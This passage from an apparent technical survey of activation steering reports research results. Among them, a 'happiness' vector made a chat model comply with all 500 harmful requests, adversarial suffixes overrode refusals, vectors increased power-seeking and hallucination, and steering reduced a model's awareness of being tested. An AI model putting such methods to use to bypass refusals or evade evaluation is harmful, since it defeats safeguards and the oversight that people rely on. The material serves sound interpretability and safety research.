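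About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids that correspond roughly to the map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 in which the highest values follow the cheese. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to 5.5, in one of these 11 grids, often sent the network to the matching place in the maze. This worked best for places near its usual path to the corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the network more effectively than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

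They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner worked only when added. Adding and subtracting a vector change the activations by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the layers that follow need not respond symmetrically.

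### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), from the group behind Othello-GPT, was the first well-known attempt to steer a language model towards the truth. It started from the observation that a model's activations can separate true answers from false ones even when the model answers falsely. The researchers worked with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs.

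Li and colleagues worked with single attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers. For every question-answer pair, they recorded each head's output at the last token, then trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top 48.

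For each selected head, they computed a direction θ from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation σ of the head's outputs along that direction. While the model writes, the method changes the output h of each selected head at every new token:

h′ = h + ασθ

Scaling by σ gives a larger shift to heads whose outputs vary more. At the chosen α of 15, the shift is 15 standard deviations, far outside a head's normal range. Because the shift is the same for every token, it can also be added to the model's biases.

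How much steering helped depended on the direction. In a comparison that used each direction at its own best strength, the difference in means raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%. The probe's weight vector reached only 34.8%, even though it is designed to separate the examples better, so the direction that best separates two groups is evidently not always the best one to steer along. A direction found with CCS, using labels only to decide which end was "true", reached 33.4%, and a random direction reached 31.2%.

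That main score is the product of truthfulness and informativeness. Both are measured because "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, so a model that always said it would be perfectly truthful but useless. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judge the answers. The last column below shows informativeness, calculated by dividing the main score by the truthfulness score. All figures are percentages.

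| Model and method | Truthful | Combined score | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 | 30.5 | 97 |
| with fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 | 77 |
| with examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 |
| with the intervention | 49.1 | 43.5 | 89 |
| with examples and the intervention | 53.5 | 51.4 | 96 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 | 32.5 | 99 |
| Alpaca with the intervention | 66.6 | 65.1 | 98 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 | 51.5 | 93 |
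| Vicuna with the intervention | 88.6 | 74.0 | 84 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The paper's headline result was Alpaca's improvement from 32.5% to 65.1%, with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna's answers became much more truthful but less informative. As the strength rises, the model says "no comment" more often, so the combined score rises at first and then falls. No single setting is correct, and Li and colleagues let users decide how much evasion to accept.

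On LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than the intervention, and combining the two scored only 1.9 points higher than the prompt alone. The intervention also barely changed how often the model ranked a true answer first in multiple-choice questions (25.7% before, 25.9% after). Much of its effect on this model may therefore be to change how the model phrases its answers or when it declines to answer, rather than which answers it ranks as most likely.

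Still, directions from TruthfulQA helped somewhat on other tests. Evasive answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because all the tests were multiple-choice. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the quiz questions in TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. Li and colleagues take their results as a sign that models may represent how likely a statement is to be true, but they don't claim that the method alone can make a model truthful.

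### Activation Addition

Inference-Time Intervention and the per-sentence vectors both need a training step. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that two short prompts can be enough to make a steering vector without training. Their main experiments used GPT-2-XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

To make a love vector, they run the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", padding the shorter prompt with spaces if the two differ in length. They record the residual stream just before a chosen layer and subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token. This gives one vector for each token position. They multiply these vectors by a strength c, usually between 3 and 15, add them to the activations for the first few tokens of the user's prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue as usual. After the prompt "I hate you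 because", the unsteered model wrote an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The layer and strength are chosen by trial and error. The love vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. At layer 20 with a strength of 10, the vector from "Anger" minus "Calm" is nearly ten times as long as the activation it is added to, so about 90% of the sum comes from the vector. GPT-2-XL still wrote coherent text with this vector added. A random vector of the same length did not make the text angry, but it also left the text coherent, which shows that the model tolerates large disturbances.

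The effect could still be a roundabout way of inserting a word into the prompt. To test this, Turner and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This had little or no effect on the text, so most of the steering effect depends on what the first 20 layers compute.

To steer the topic, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer. With steering at layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by 12.5% on real documents about weddings and by 0.6% on unrelated ones. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence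 instead lowered perplexity by 11% on the wedding documents but raised it by 13% on the others.

To check whether the wedding vector damaged unrelated knowledge, they tested it on 29,774 fill-in sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts, such as what a salad spinner removes. The vector hardly changed how often the right word was among the model's top predictions. But the test covered only one vector on one topic, and that vector worked at a strength of only 1, so the result may not hold for vectors that need ten times that strength.

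Turner and colleagues later had two larger models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B, continue film reviews, and measured the sentiment of the continuations. With the love vector, the share of negative reviews that received a positive continuation rose from 44.5% to 56.4% for OPT and from 41.7% to 66.9% for Llama. The text became less fluent, and its perplexity, measured by a separate model, more than doubled for both. Llama's continuations were also less relevant to the reviews. The same vector reduced toxic language by 17% in OPT and 5% in Llama.

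The sample texts that made the method popular are weaker evidence than these measurements. For each one, Turner and colleagues generated three pairs of texts, with and without steering, and printed the pair they found most convincing. They tried many prompts before finding ones that worked, and they published some failures. For example, adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" had no visible effect, though they tested this at a different layer. When they repeated their demonstrations on Llama-1-13B, three failed, including the anger vector and one meant to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A vector from a single pair of prompts also includes unintended differences between them, which is why Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

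## The paper that named the field (October 2023)

The first steering experiments each dealt with one or two behaviours. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues, a group of 21 researchers around the non-profit Center for AI Safety, applied one procedure to more than ten behaviours, from lying to reciting famous quotations. They also argued that this kind of work was a separate way of studying neural networks, with its own unit of analysis.

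### Populations of neurons instead of circuits

The argument starts from a division in neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition through connections between individual neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it through patterns of activity across large populations of neurons, which scientists can study without tracing every connection. Circuit researchers follow the first view. Zou and colleagues wanted a counterpart to the second, with representations as the basic unit instead of neurons or circuits.

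The paper argued that finding a circuit took a great deal of manual work, and that the known circuits explained only simple behaviours, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence. It also questioned whether circuits could explain a whole network even in principle, because networks with a residual stream often keep working after someone removes an entire layer. Layers may therefore refine a shared representation little by little, with no single layer being indispensable. The paper also drew an analogy with assembly code, which determines what a program does, though few people would try to understand a large program by reading it.

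The analogies show that a higher level of description can be useful, but not that a vector computed from a few dozen prompts is the right description. The evidence from removing layers is more specific, though a circuit with backup parts would also keep working without one of them.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

The paper's method for finding directions is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), named after brain scanning. It treats concepts and functions differently. A concept is something a text can contain, such as truthfulness or happiness, while a function is something the model does, such as lying.

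The researcher puts each text into a template that prompts the model to assess a concept and ends where the model would answer. The template for truthfulness presents a question and an answer, then ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". When Zou and colleagues gave the model scenarios without a template, LAT was much less accurate at identifying the more pleasant of two scenarios.

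To find a direction for a function, the researchers had the model process the same response under two opposing instructions. For honesty, they used the same true statement after each instruction. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person.

The next step is to record activations. For concepts, LAT by default uses the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. For functions, it uses every token of the response, because the model has to stay honest or dishonest throughout. The default for concepts can make LAT more sensitive to a user's guess. In LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, adding a random guess from the user to the prompt lowered LAT's accuracy on pleasant scenarios from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token "happiness" in the template.

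LAT then arranges the activations in pairs, typically between 5 and 128, subtracts one member of each pair from the other, and rescales the differences. The first principal component of these differences, the line along which they vary most, gives the reading vector. For concepts, even random pairs often work, since two random scenarios usually differ in how happy they are. For functions, the researcher knows which activation came from which instruction, and LAT reverses every second difference:

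dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The reversal is necessary because principal component analysis subtracts the average before it looks for variation. In the earlier worked example, the honest-minus-dishonest differences were (2,0) and (4,−2), with an average of (3,−1). Subtracting this average leaves (−1,1) and (1,−1), so the analysis would return the line along (1,−1), which reflects only how the two pairs differ from each other. Reversing the second difference gives (2,0) and (−4,2), whose average is (−1,1). This leaves (3,−1) and (−3,1), and the analysis returns the line along (3,−1), the difference in means. (The example omits the rescaling.)

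Either direction along the line could stand for "honest", so LAT uses the one that best fits the labels of some examples. Zou and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the layer. They call the method unsupervised because labels don't affect the line itself, but it still needs a few labels. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a small fraction of runs found a line that reflected some superficial feature of the texts, and these did much worse than average.

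### Four kinds of test

Zou and colleagues propose four tests for a direction, including correlation and manipulation. In a correlation test, researchers check whether the direction's scores predict the concept in new examples, preferably of a different kind from the ones used to find it. This is the weakest evidence, because a direction can track something that only accompanies the concept. In a manipulation test, researchers strengthen or suppress the direction and compare the output with a baseline. A change shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but the model may not use it that way without the intervention, especially if the added vector pushes activations outside their usual range.

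Termination tests whether the direction is necessary. Researchers remove it and measure what the model can no longer do. Performance may drop only because the removal caused incidental damage, so the amnesic probing experiments on BERT also removed random directions for comparison. Performance may also hold up because later layers compensated, as they can for a missing layer. In recovery, the most demanding test, researchers remove the concept completely and then restore only the candidate direction. If performance returns, the direction is sufficient, but the test requires a way to remove everything else that encodes the concept.

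Most of the paper's experiments test correlation and manipulation, and none tests recovery. A study of utility (how pleasant a scenario is) used the three tests other than recovery to compare five kinds of direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The weights of a logistic regression predicted utility best, but adding or subtracting them had little or no effect on the text. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" did well on correlation and manipulation, but removing it caused no noticeable loss. The difference in means did best overall. It beat principal component analysis, LAT's usual last step, which is therefore attractive mainly when labels are missing. The manipulation test used a sentiment classifier to judge 40-token continuations of 250 scenarios, so it may have measured cheerful wording as much as utility.

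### Three ways to change the representation

The simplest control method is to add the reading vector to the model's activations. This takes almost no extra computation at run time, but it shifts the activations in the same direction for every input.

A contrast vector is specific to each input. The model processes the input x under two opposing prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and the difference between the activations becomes the steering vector:

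v(x) = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)

Changes to one layer carry over to later layers, so the contrast vector method alters the earliest chosen layer before it computes the vector for the next. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues used a strength of 0.25 at every third layer from layer 8. Like the first method, contrast vectors have no training loss, but they need more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

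Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) pays this cost during training. It attaches adapters to the model's attention blocks. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix, so that training has to adjust only a small fraction of the usual number of weights. The original model stays frozen and supplies a target for each chosen layer:

target = a(x) + α(a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)) + βv

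Here v is an optional reading vector. The adapters learn to produce the target from the plain input, without either prompt:

loss = Σ ‖a′(x) − target‖

In this formula, a′ is the activation with the adapters attached, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. The loss counts only tokens in the response. For honesty, Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0, so they didn't use the reading vector. They trained for 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, on general instructions unrelated to the test questions. Each step takes three passes through the original model and one through the adapted model, plus the update. After training, the adapters can be merged into the weights so that the model runs at its normal speed.

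They compared the methods on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, scored by how often the model ranks the true answer first. The figures are percentages for LLaMA-2-Chat:

| Method | Extra cost per answer | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | none | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Vector from one pair of prompts | almost none | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | almost none | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | over three times the computation | 47.9 | 54.0 |
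| LoRRA | negligible after training | 42.3 | 47.5 |

The second row shows a variant of Activation Addition. The headline gain of 18.1 points comes from contrast vectors on the 13B model. A fixed reading vector, the closest of the three methods to what most people now mean by steering, gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points. Zou and colleagues report that asking the model to be truthful did not help, but they give no figure.

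For refusals, they tried a conditional change that strengthens whichever side of the direction an activation is already on:

a′ = a + sign(a · v)v

The direction came from harmful and harmless instructions given to Vicuna-13B. It still separated the two more than 90% of the time when an attacker had added a nonsense suffix that made the model comply. Under this attack, the model refused 16% of harmful requests. The conditional change raised this to 83%, and plain addition raised it to 81%. Both lowered the share of harmless requests that the model followed from 98% to 92%, so the condition made little difference against this attack. The condition helped more against a simpler attack, where the conditional change raised refusals from 65% to 84% and plain addition raised them to 78%.

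### Truthfulness and lying

LAT did better at reading truthfulness than any of the control methods did at producing it. The table shows accuracy on the same TruthfulQA questions, in per cent:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Model rates each answer's truthfulness | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT from 50 science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
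| LAT from 5 model-written examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT from 6 standard example questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

Three unrelated sets of examples led to similar accuracy, which is good evidence that the directions capture something general. Zou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first row largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model knows the right answer and gives another. But asking the 70B model to rate each answer, as in the second row, already closes about 29 of the 40 points between the first row and the best LAT result, so much of the gap depends on how the question is asked. A model can also assign a high probability to a common misconception because people often write it, without any attempt to deceive.

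On average, LAT also beat prompts with worked examples on five other question-answering benchmarks. Its lead ranged from 0.8 points on CommonsenseQA to 10.8 on OpenbookQA and RACE. The paper's only test on a language model with fewer than 3 billion parameters used DeBERTa, a successor to BERT with about 1.5 billion. Across six datasets, LAT averaged 82% accuracy and Contrast-Consistent Search averaged 69%.

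The evidence on lying is weaker. The honesty direction distinguished the honest instruction from the dishonest one in over 90% of new examples. Since the same true statement followed both instructions, this shows that the direction can identify which role the model was given, but not that it can detect a lie. To build a lie detector, Zou and colleagues added up the scores from 20 middle layers at each token. They demonstrated it on a handful of conversations with a 33-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, but did not report rates of missed lies or false alarms.

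In one of these conversations, a student's teacher has lost the grades. The model truthfully reported a D−, but the detector still reacted. At that token, the model gave D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%, which Zou and colleagues interpret as a leaning towards dishonesty. The detector also reacted when the model merely discussed the temptation to lie. They acknowledge that it may respond to the topic of lying as well as the act. They also report that adding or subtracting the direction controlled honesty "in all cases", but they don't say how many cases there were, and the printed examples are about the world's highest mountain.

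### Power-seeking, emotion and memorisation

Zou and colleagues tested power-seeking by using LoRRA to train models towards or away from playing a "power-seeking and immoral" character. They then had the models play 30 text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which measures how much power the player gains, how immorally it acts and how well it plays.

| Model and control | Game reward | Power | Immorality |
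|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, towards | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, none | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, towards | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, none | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering away from the character lowered the power and immorality scores by 4% to 7% without hurting the reward. Steering toward it had almost no effect on the 13B model. The changes are small and reported without error bars. They are also weak evidence about power-seeking alone, because the training targeted power and immorality together. The evidence for separate detectors of the two traits consists of sample outputs, and the immorality detector also reacted to the words "use the gun" in a harmless context.

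To study emotions, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without naming them. The activations of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B formed a separate cluster for each emotion, and the clusters became clearer in later layers. The researchers then added either the happiness or the sadness vector while the model responded to 500 harmful requests. The model complied with all of the requests when they added the happiness vector, and with none when they added the sadness vector or no vector.

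The paper compares the model's greater compliance under the happiness vector to that of people, who tend to be more compliant in a good mood, though it doesn't claim that the model has feelings. The size of the effect is clear, but its cause is uncertain. The happiness vector may also encode agreement or enthusiasm, or may disrupt whatever makes the model refuse. The paper reports no comparison with a random vector of the same length for this experiment, which would have been useful.

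The memorisation experiment did include such controls. Zou and colleagues derived one direction from famous quotations paired with imitations by GPT-4, and another from the openings of famous books paired with imitations. Each direction also worked on the other kind of text. Without steering, LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of more than 100 well-known quotations word for word. Subtracting the quotation direction reduced this to 47.6%, and subtracting the book direction reduced it to 37.9%. Subtracting vectors with the same numbers in shuffled order left it at 85.4% and 87.4%. The model's accuracy in dating historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. This is the most convincing control experiment in the paper, because it rules out general damage to the model as the main explanation for the drop in memorised quotations.

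Each claim about editing knowledge rests on a single example. In one, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still placed the Louvre in Paris. In another, steering increased or decreased how much it wrote about dogs. Later work tested the reliability of steering on many more inputs.

### The reply from circuit researchers

Zou and colleagues accept that research should proceed both top-down and bottom-up, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models*, also treat the two approaches as complementary. Researchers disagree about which deserves more effort. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that top-down methods find only the concepts researchers thought to look for, while a model may use concepts unfamiliar to people.

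Another objection is that when nobody knows why a fix works, nobody can predict when the fault will return. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares such fixes to repairing software by switching settings at random until the fault disappears. In the happiness experiment, for example, LAT provides a vector that removes refusals, but no account of why it does so or what else might have the same effect. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also answers the complaint that circuits are too complicated. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, whereas his team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. However, they had to train new models with sparse connections to do this.

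Hendrycks, the senior author of the 2023 paper, criticized circuit research more strongly two years later. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that no explanation short enough for a person to understand can capture a model with terabytes of weights, and that any summary will leave out the unusual cases where the risks often lie. They cite a months-long attempt to find a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which found components that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. But a single direction is an even shorter summary than a circuit, so the objection about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering.

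Practice has since moved some way towards Hendrycks's position, though for different reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and advised researchers to try prompting, steering and probes before anything more elaborate. It argued that researchers should judge methods by their results on concrete tasks, but did not call for an end to work on circuits. One example was an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, did no better there than an ordinary steering vector at making the model less aware that it was being tested.

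## New ways to find and apply directions (December 2023 to 2026)

A steering vector computed from a few prompts captures accidental features of those prompts as well as the intended concept, and adding it shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every input. It is also derived from text the model reads, although it is used to change what the model writes. From December 2023, researchers tried to fix these problems by using more data, training vectors on the model's outputs, and using operations other than addition.

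### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

Contrastive activation addition reduces the influence of any single prompt. Rimsky and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. Each question gives two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. The vector is the difference in means at that letter:

v = (1/n) Σ (a(question, matching letter) − a(question, opposite letter))

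The two texts in each pair differ only in one token, the answer letter, so topic and wording cancel within the pair. The effect of the letter cancels across pairs only if A and B match the behaviour equally often. Activations always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

Rimsky and colleagues collected 290 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours and steered the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and added them at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. In the 7B model, layer 13 worked best. The table shows results for that layer on 50 new questions per behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent or added. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability, in per cent, of the option matching the behaviour. For the open-ended figures,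 GPT-4 rated free answers from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Pairs | Multiple choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | Open-ended (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 360 | 15 / 30 / 75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 20 / 64 / 91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 39 / 81 / 90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 40 / 75 / 73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 27 / 34 / 62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
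| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 54 / 69 / 62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 42 / 74 / 89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

AI coordination means siding with other AI systems over people, corrigibility means accepting correction, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because the highest score in the rating instructions was for accepting being switched off.

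Subtracting the vector lowered all seven multiple-choice scores. Adding it raised five of them but lowered the scores for sycophancy and, slightly, myopic reward. In free answers, the refusal vector had almost no effect, and AI coordination rose whether its vector was added or subtracted. The paper's tables don't support its claim that the method steers every behaviour consistently. Multiple-choice results are also a poor guide to free answers, since adding the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but raised the free-answer score.

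To look for side effects, Rimsky and colleagues tested the 13B model on 570 questions from MMLU, reduced to two options each. The unsteered model gave the right option an average probability of 63%, and the steered versions gave it between 57% and 65%. The researchers call this effect insignificant, but guessing would score 50%, so a fall from 63% to 57% removes almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

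A vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, though its effect fell steeply from about layer 17. Vectors from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so chat training must have preserved much of this encoding.

### Vectors that carry a task

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow" without being told the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model encodes which task to do. They began by averaging the last-token activation over many antonym prompts. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a single new word, it produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

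A whole activation contains much besides the task, so they searched for the attention heads that carry it. They recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task, then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show a consistent task. In these runs they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

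effect(head) = p(right answer, head replaced) − p(right answer)

They averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the strongest heads, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. They added this vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French.

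| Model | Word alone | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures count only questions that the model answered correctly when it saw ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The plain average of whole activations reached only 9.5% on single words in GPT-J, so most of the improvement came from selecting the heads.

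Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers. In support, they found that the vector had little effect when they added it near the end of the network. It also doesn't work like the "king" minus "man" arithmetic of the 2013 word vectors, because no single offset can lead both from "hot" to its antonym "cold" and from "cold" back to "hot".

Some tasks can nevertheless be combined by arithmetic. To make a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, they computed

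last capital = last item + capital of first item − first item

With this vector, the model answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 15% with a function vector extracted directly from that task and 32% with a prompt containing ten examples. Other combinations failed. The combined vector for translating the last word into French reached 6%, compared with 45% for a ten-example prompt.

Later work made the heads easier to find but raised doubts about how general they are. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies them with one run per prompt and no shuffled copies. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

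### Vectors trained on outputs

Cao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) that an activation recorded at an answer letter may not represent the behaviour that the letter stands for. They gave Llama 2 Chat a question about secretly keeping buried gold, followed by the letter for keeping it. Even with the wealth-seeking vector from contrastive activation addition applied, the model still recommended honesty. Rimsky and colleagues had reported that the model usually goes on to justify the letter it is given, but their printed example was a harmless question about religion. The two observations are compatible if the letter loses its influence when the option conflicts with the model's safety training.

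Cao and colleagues therefore trained the vector on complete answers. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation, needs questions that each come with a wanted answer and an opposite one. The model's weights stay frozen, and v starts at zero. At each step, a random sign d, either +1 or −1, determines whether v is added or subtracted. For an answer r, the change in log-probability is

Δ(r) = log p(r | question, with dv added) − log p(r | question)

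and training minimises

loss = −log σ(dβ(Δ(wanted) − Δ(opposite)))

When d is +1, the loss falls as adding the vector makes the wanted answer more likely relative to the opposite one. When d is −1, the loss falls as subtracting the same vector makes the opposite answer relatively more likely. The constant β controls how far the steered model can move from the original. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a common way of fine-tuning chat models, but here training changes only one vector.

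GPT-4 rated the 7B model's outputs on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the power-seeking vector raised the power-seeking score from 1.67 to 2.38, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.20. Adding a hallucination vector raised the score for made-up content from 1.37 to 2.64. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within half a percentage point for all four persona vectors tested. Cao and colleagues found that their vectors gave a wider range of control than contrastive activation addition. However, they applied the older method at layer 15, and Rimsky and colleagues had found that layer 13 and its neighbours worked best for this model.

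Cao and colleagues also added the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors together. The power score rose to 2.67 and the wealth score to 2.30, each higher than with its own vector alone. They present this as synergy, but it also means that the two vectors can't be adjusted independently.

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, trains the operation as well as the direction. Its main version, LoReFT, changes an activation only within a small subspace:

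a′ = a + Rᵀ(Wa + b − Ra)

The r rows of R are perpendicular directions of length one, where r is much smaller than the model's width. Ra gives the activation's coordinates along these directions, and the method replaces them with Wa + b. Several earlier operations are special cases. If W equals R, the formula adds the fixed vector Rᵀb. If W and b are both zero, the formula reduces to projection removal. In general, the size of the change depends on the activation.

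Training adjusts R, W and b to make the correct output y more probable, while the model stays frozen:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | input, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the usual objective of fine-tuning, so *ReFT* compares its method with LoRA, the standard way to fine-tune a model by training small added matrices. On eight commonsense benchmarks with Llama-3 8B, LoReFT averaged 86.6% and LoRA 80.8%, although LoReFT trained only 0.026% as many parameters as the model contains, and LoRA 0.7%. On arithmetic with LLaMA-7B, LoRA did better, scoring 46.9% to LoReFT's 42.6%. LoReFT edits the model's representations of only a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and *ReFT* suggests that the effect of these edits weakens over a long chain of reasoning. *ReFT* also notes that some earlier methods had their settings tuned on the test questions, which would inflate their scores.

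The method also works in small models, but it compares less favorably with other methods there. With the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base, it averaged 84.2% on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 84.7% for LoRA and 85.6% for full fine-tuning.

### Matching more than the average

Adding a difference in means gives one set of activations the same average as another. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved that this is the smallest change that does so. Suppose a map moves each activation of the source class by some vector δ. For the averages to match, the average of δ must be μ′ − μ, where μ is the source average and μ′ the target average. The mean squared change is

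E‖δ‖² = ‖μ′ − μ‖² + the variance of δ

so it is smallest when the variance is zero and every activation moves by the same vector. Once the averages match, no linear classifier can tell the two classes apart better than chance. A non-linear classifier may still do so, as in the earlier experiments on erasing gender from word vectors.

The proof covers a map that changes only inputs from the source class, such as toxic text. Ordinary steering adds the vector to every input, so the proof justifies the choice of direction but not the usual way of applying it.

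Singh and colleagues also derived the smallest change that matches the covariance, which describes how activations spread around their average:

a′ = μ′ + W(a − μ)

W = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2)

Here Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices of the source and target classes. In one dimension, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, then an activation of 1 moves to 8 and an activation of −1 moves to 4. Adding μ′ − μ alone would move them to 7 and 5. When the covariances are equal, W has no effect and the formula just adds μ′ − μ.

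The extra accuracy requires much more data. The formula needs covariance matrices of full rank, and estimating these for a model of width 4,096 takes more than 4,096 examples of each class. The datasets of Rimsky and colleagues had at most 1,000 pairs. With fewer examples, a researcher has to simplify the matrices, for example by treating each coordinate separately.

Even the affine map treats each class as a single cloud of points. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, observed several clusters within one concept in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They divide each class into clusters, match source clusters to nearby target clusters, and compute a shift dᵢ for each source cluster. The change is then a weighted average of these shifts:

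a′ = a + Σᵢ wᵢ(a)dᵢ

The weight wᵢ is larger when the activation is close to cluster i, so the steering direction varies smoothly from one input to another.

Addition also changes an activation's length, which may take it outside the range the later layers normally receive. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) avoids this by rotating activations within a plane. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the plane, and p is the part of the activation that lies in it, the method computes

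a′ = a − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The angle θ replaces the steering strength. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, turning the activation (2,2) to point along v = (3,−1) gives (2.68,−0.89), which has the same length.

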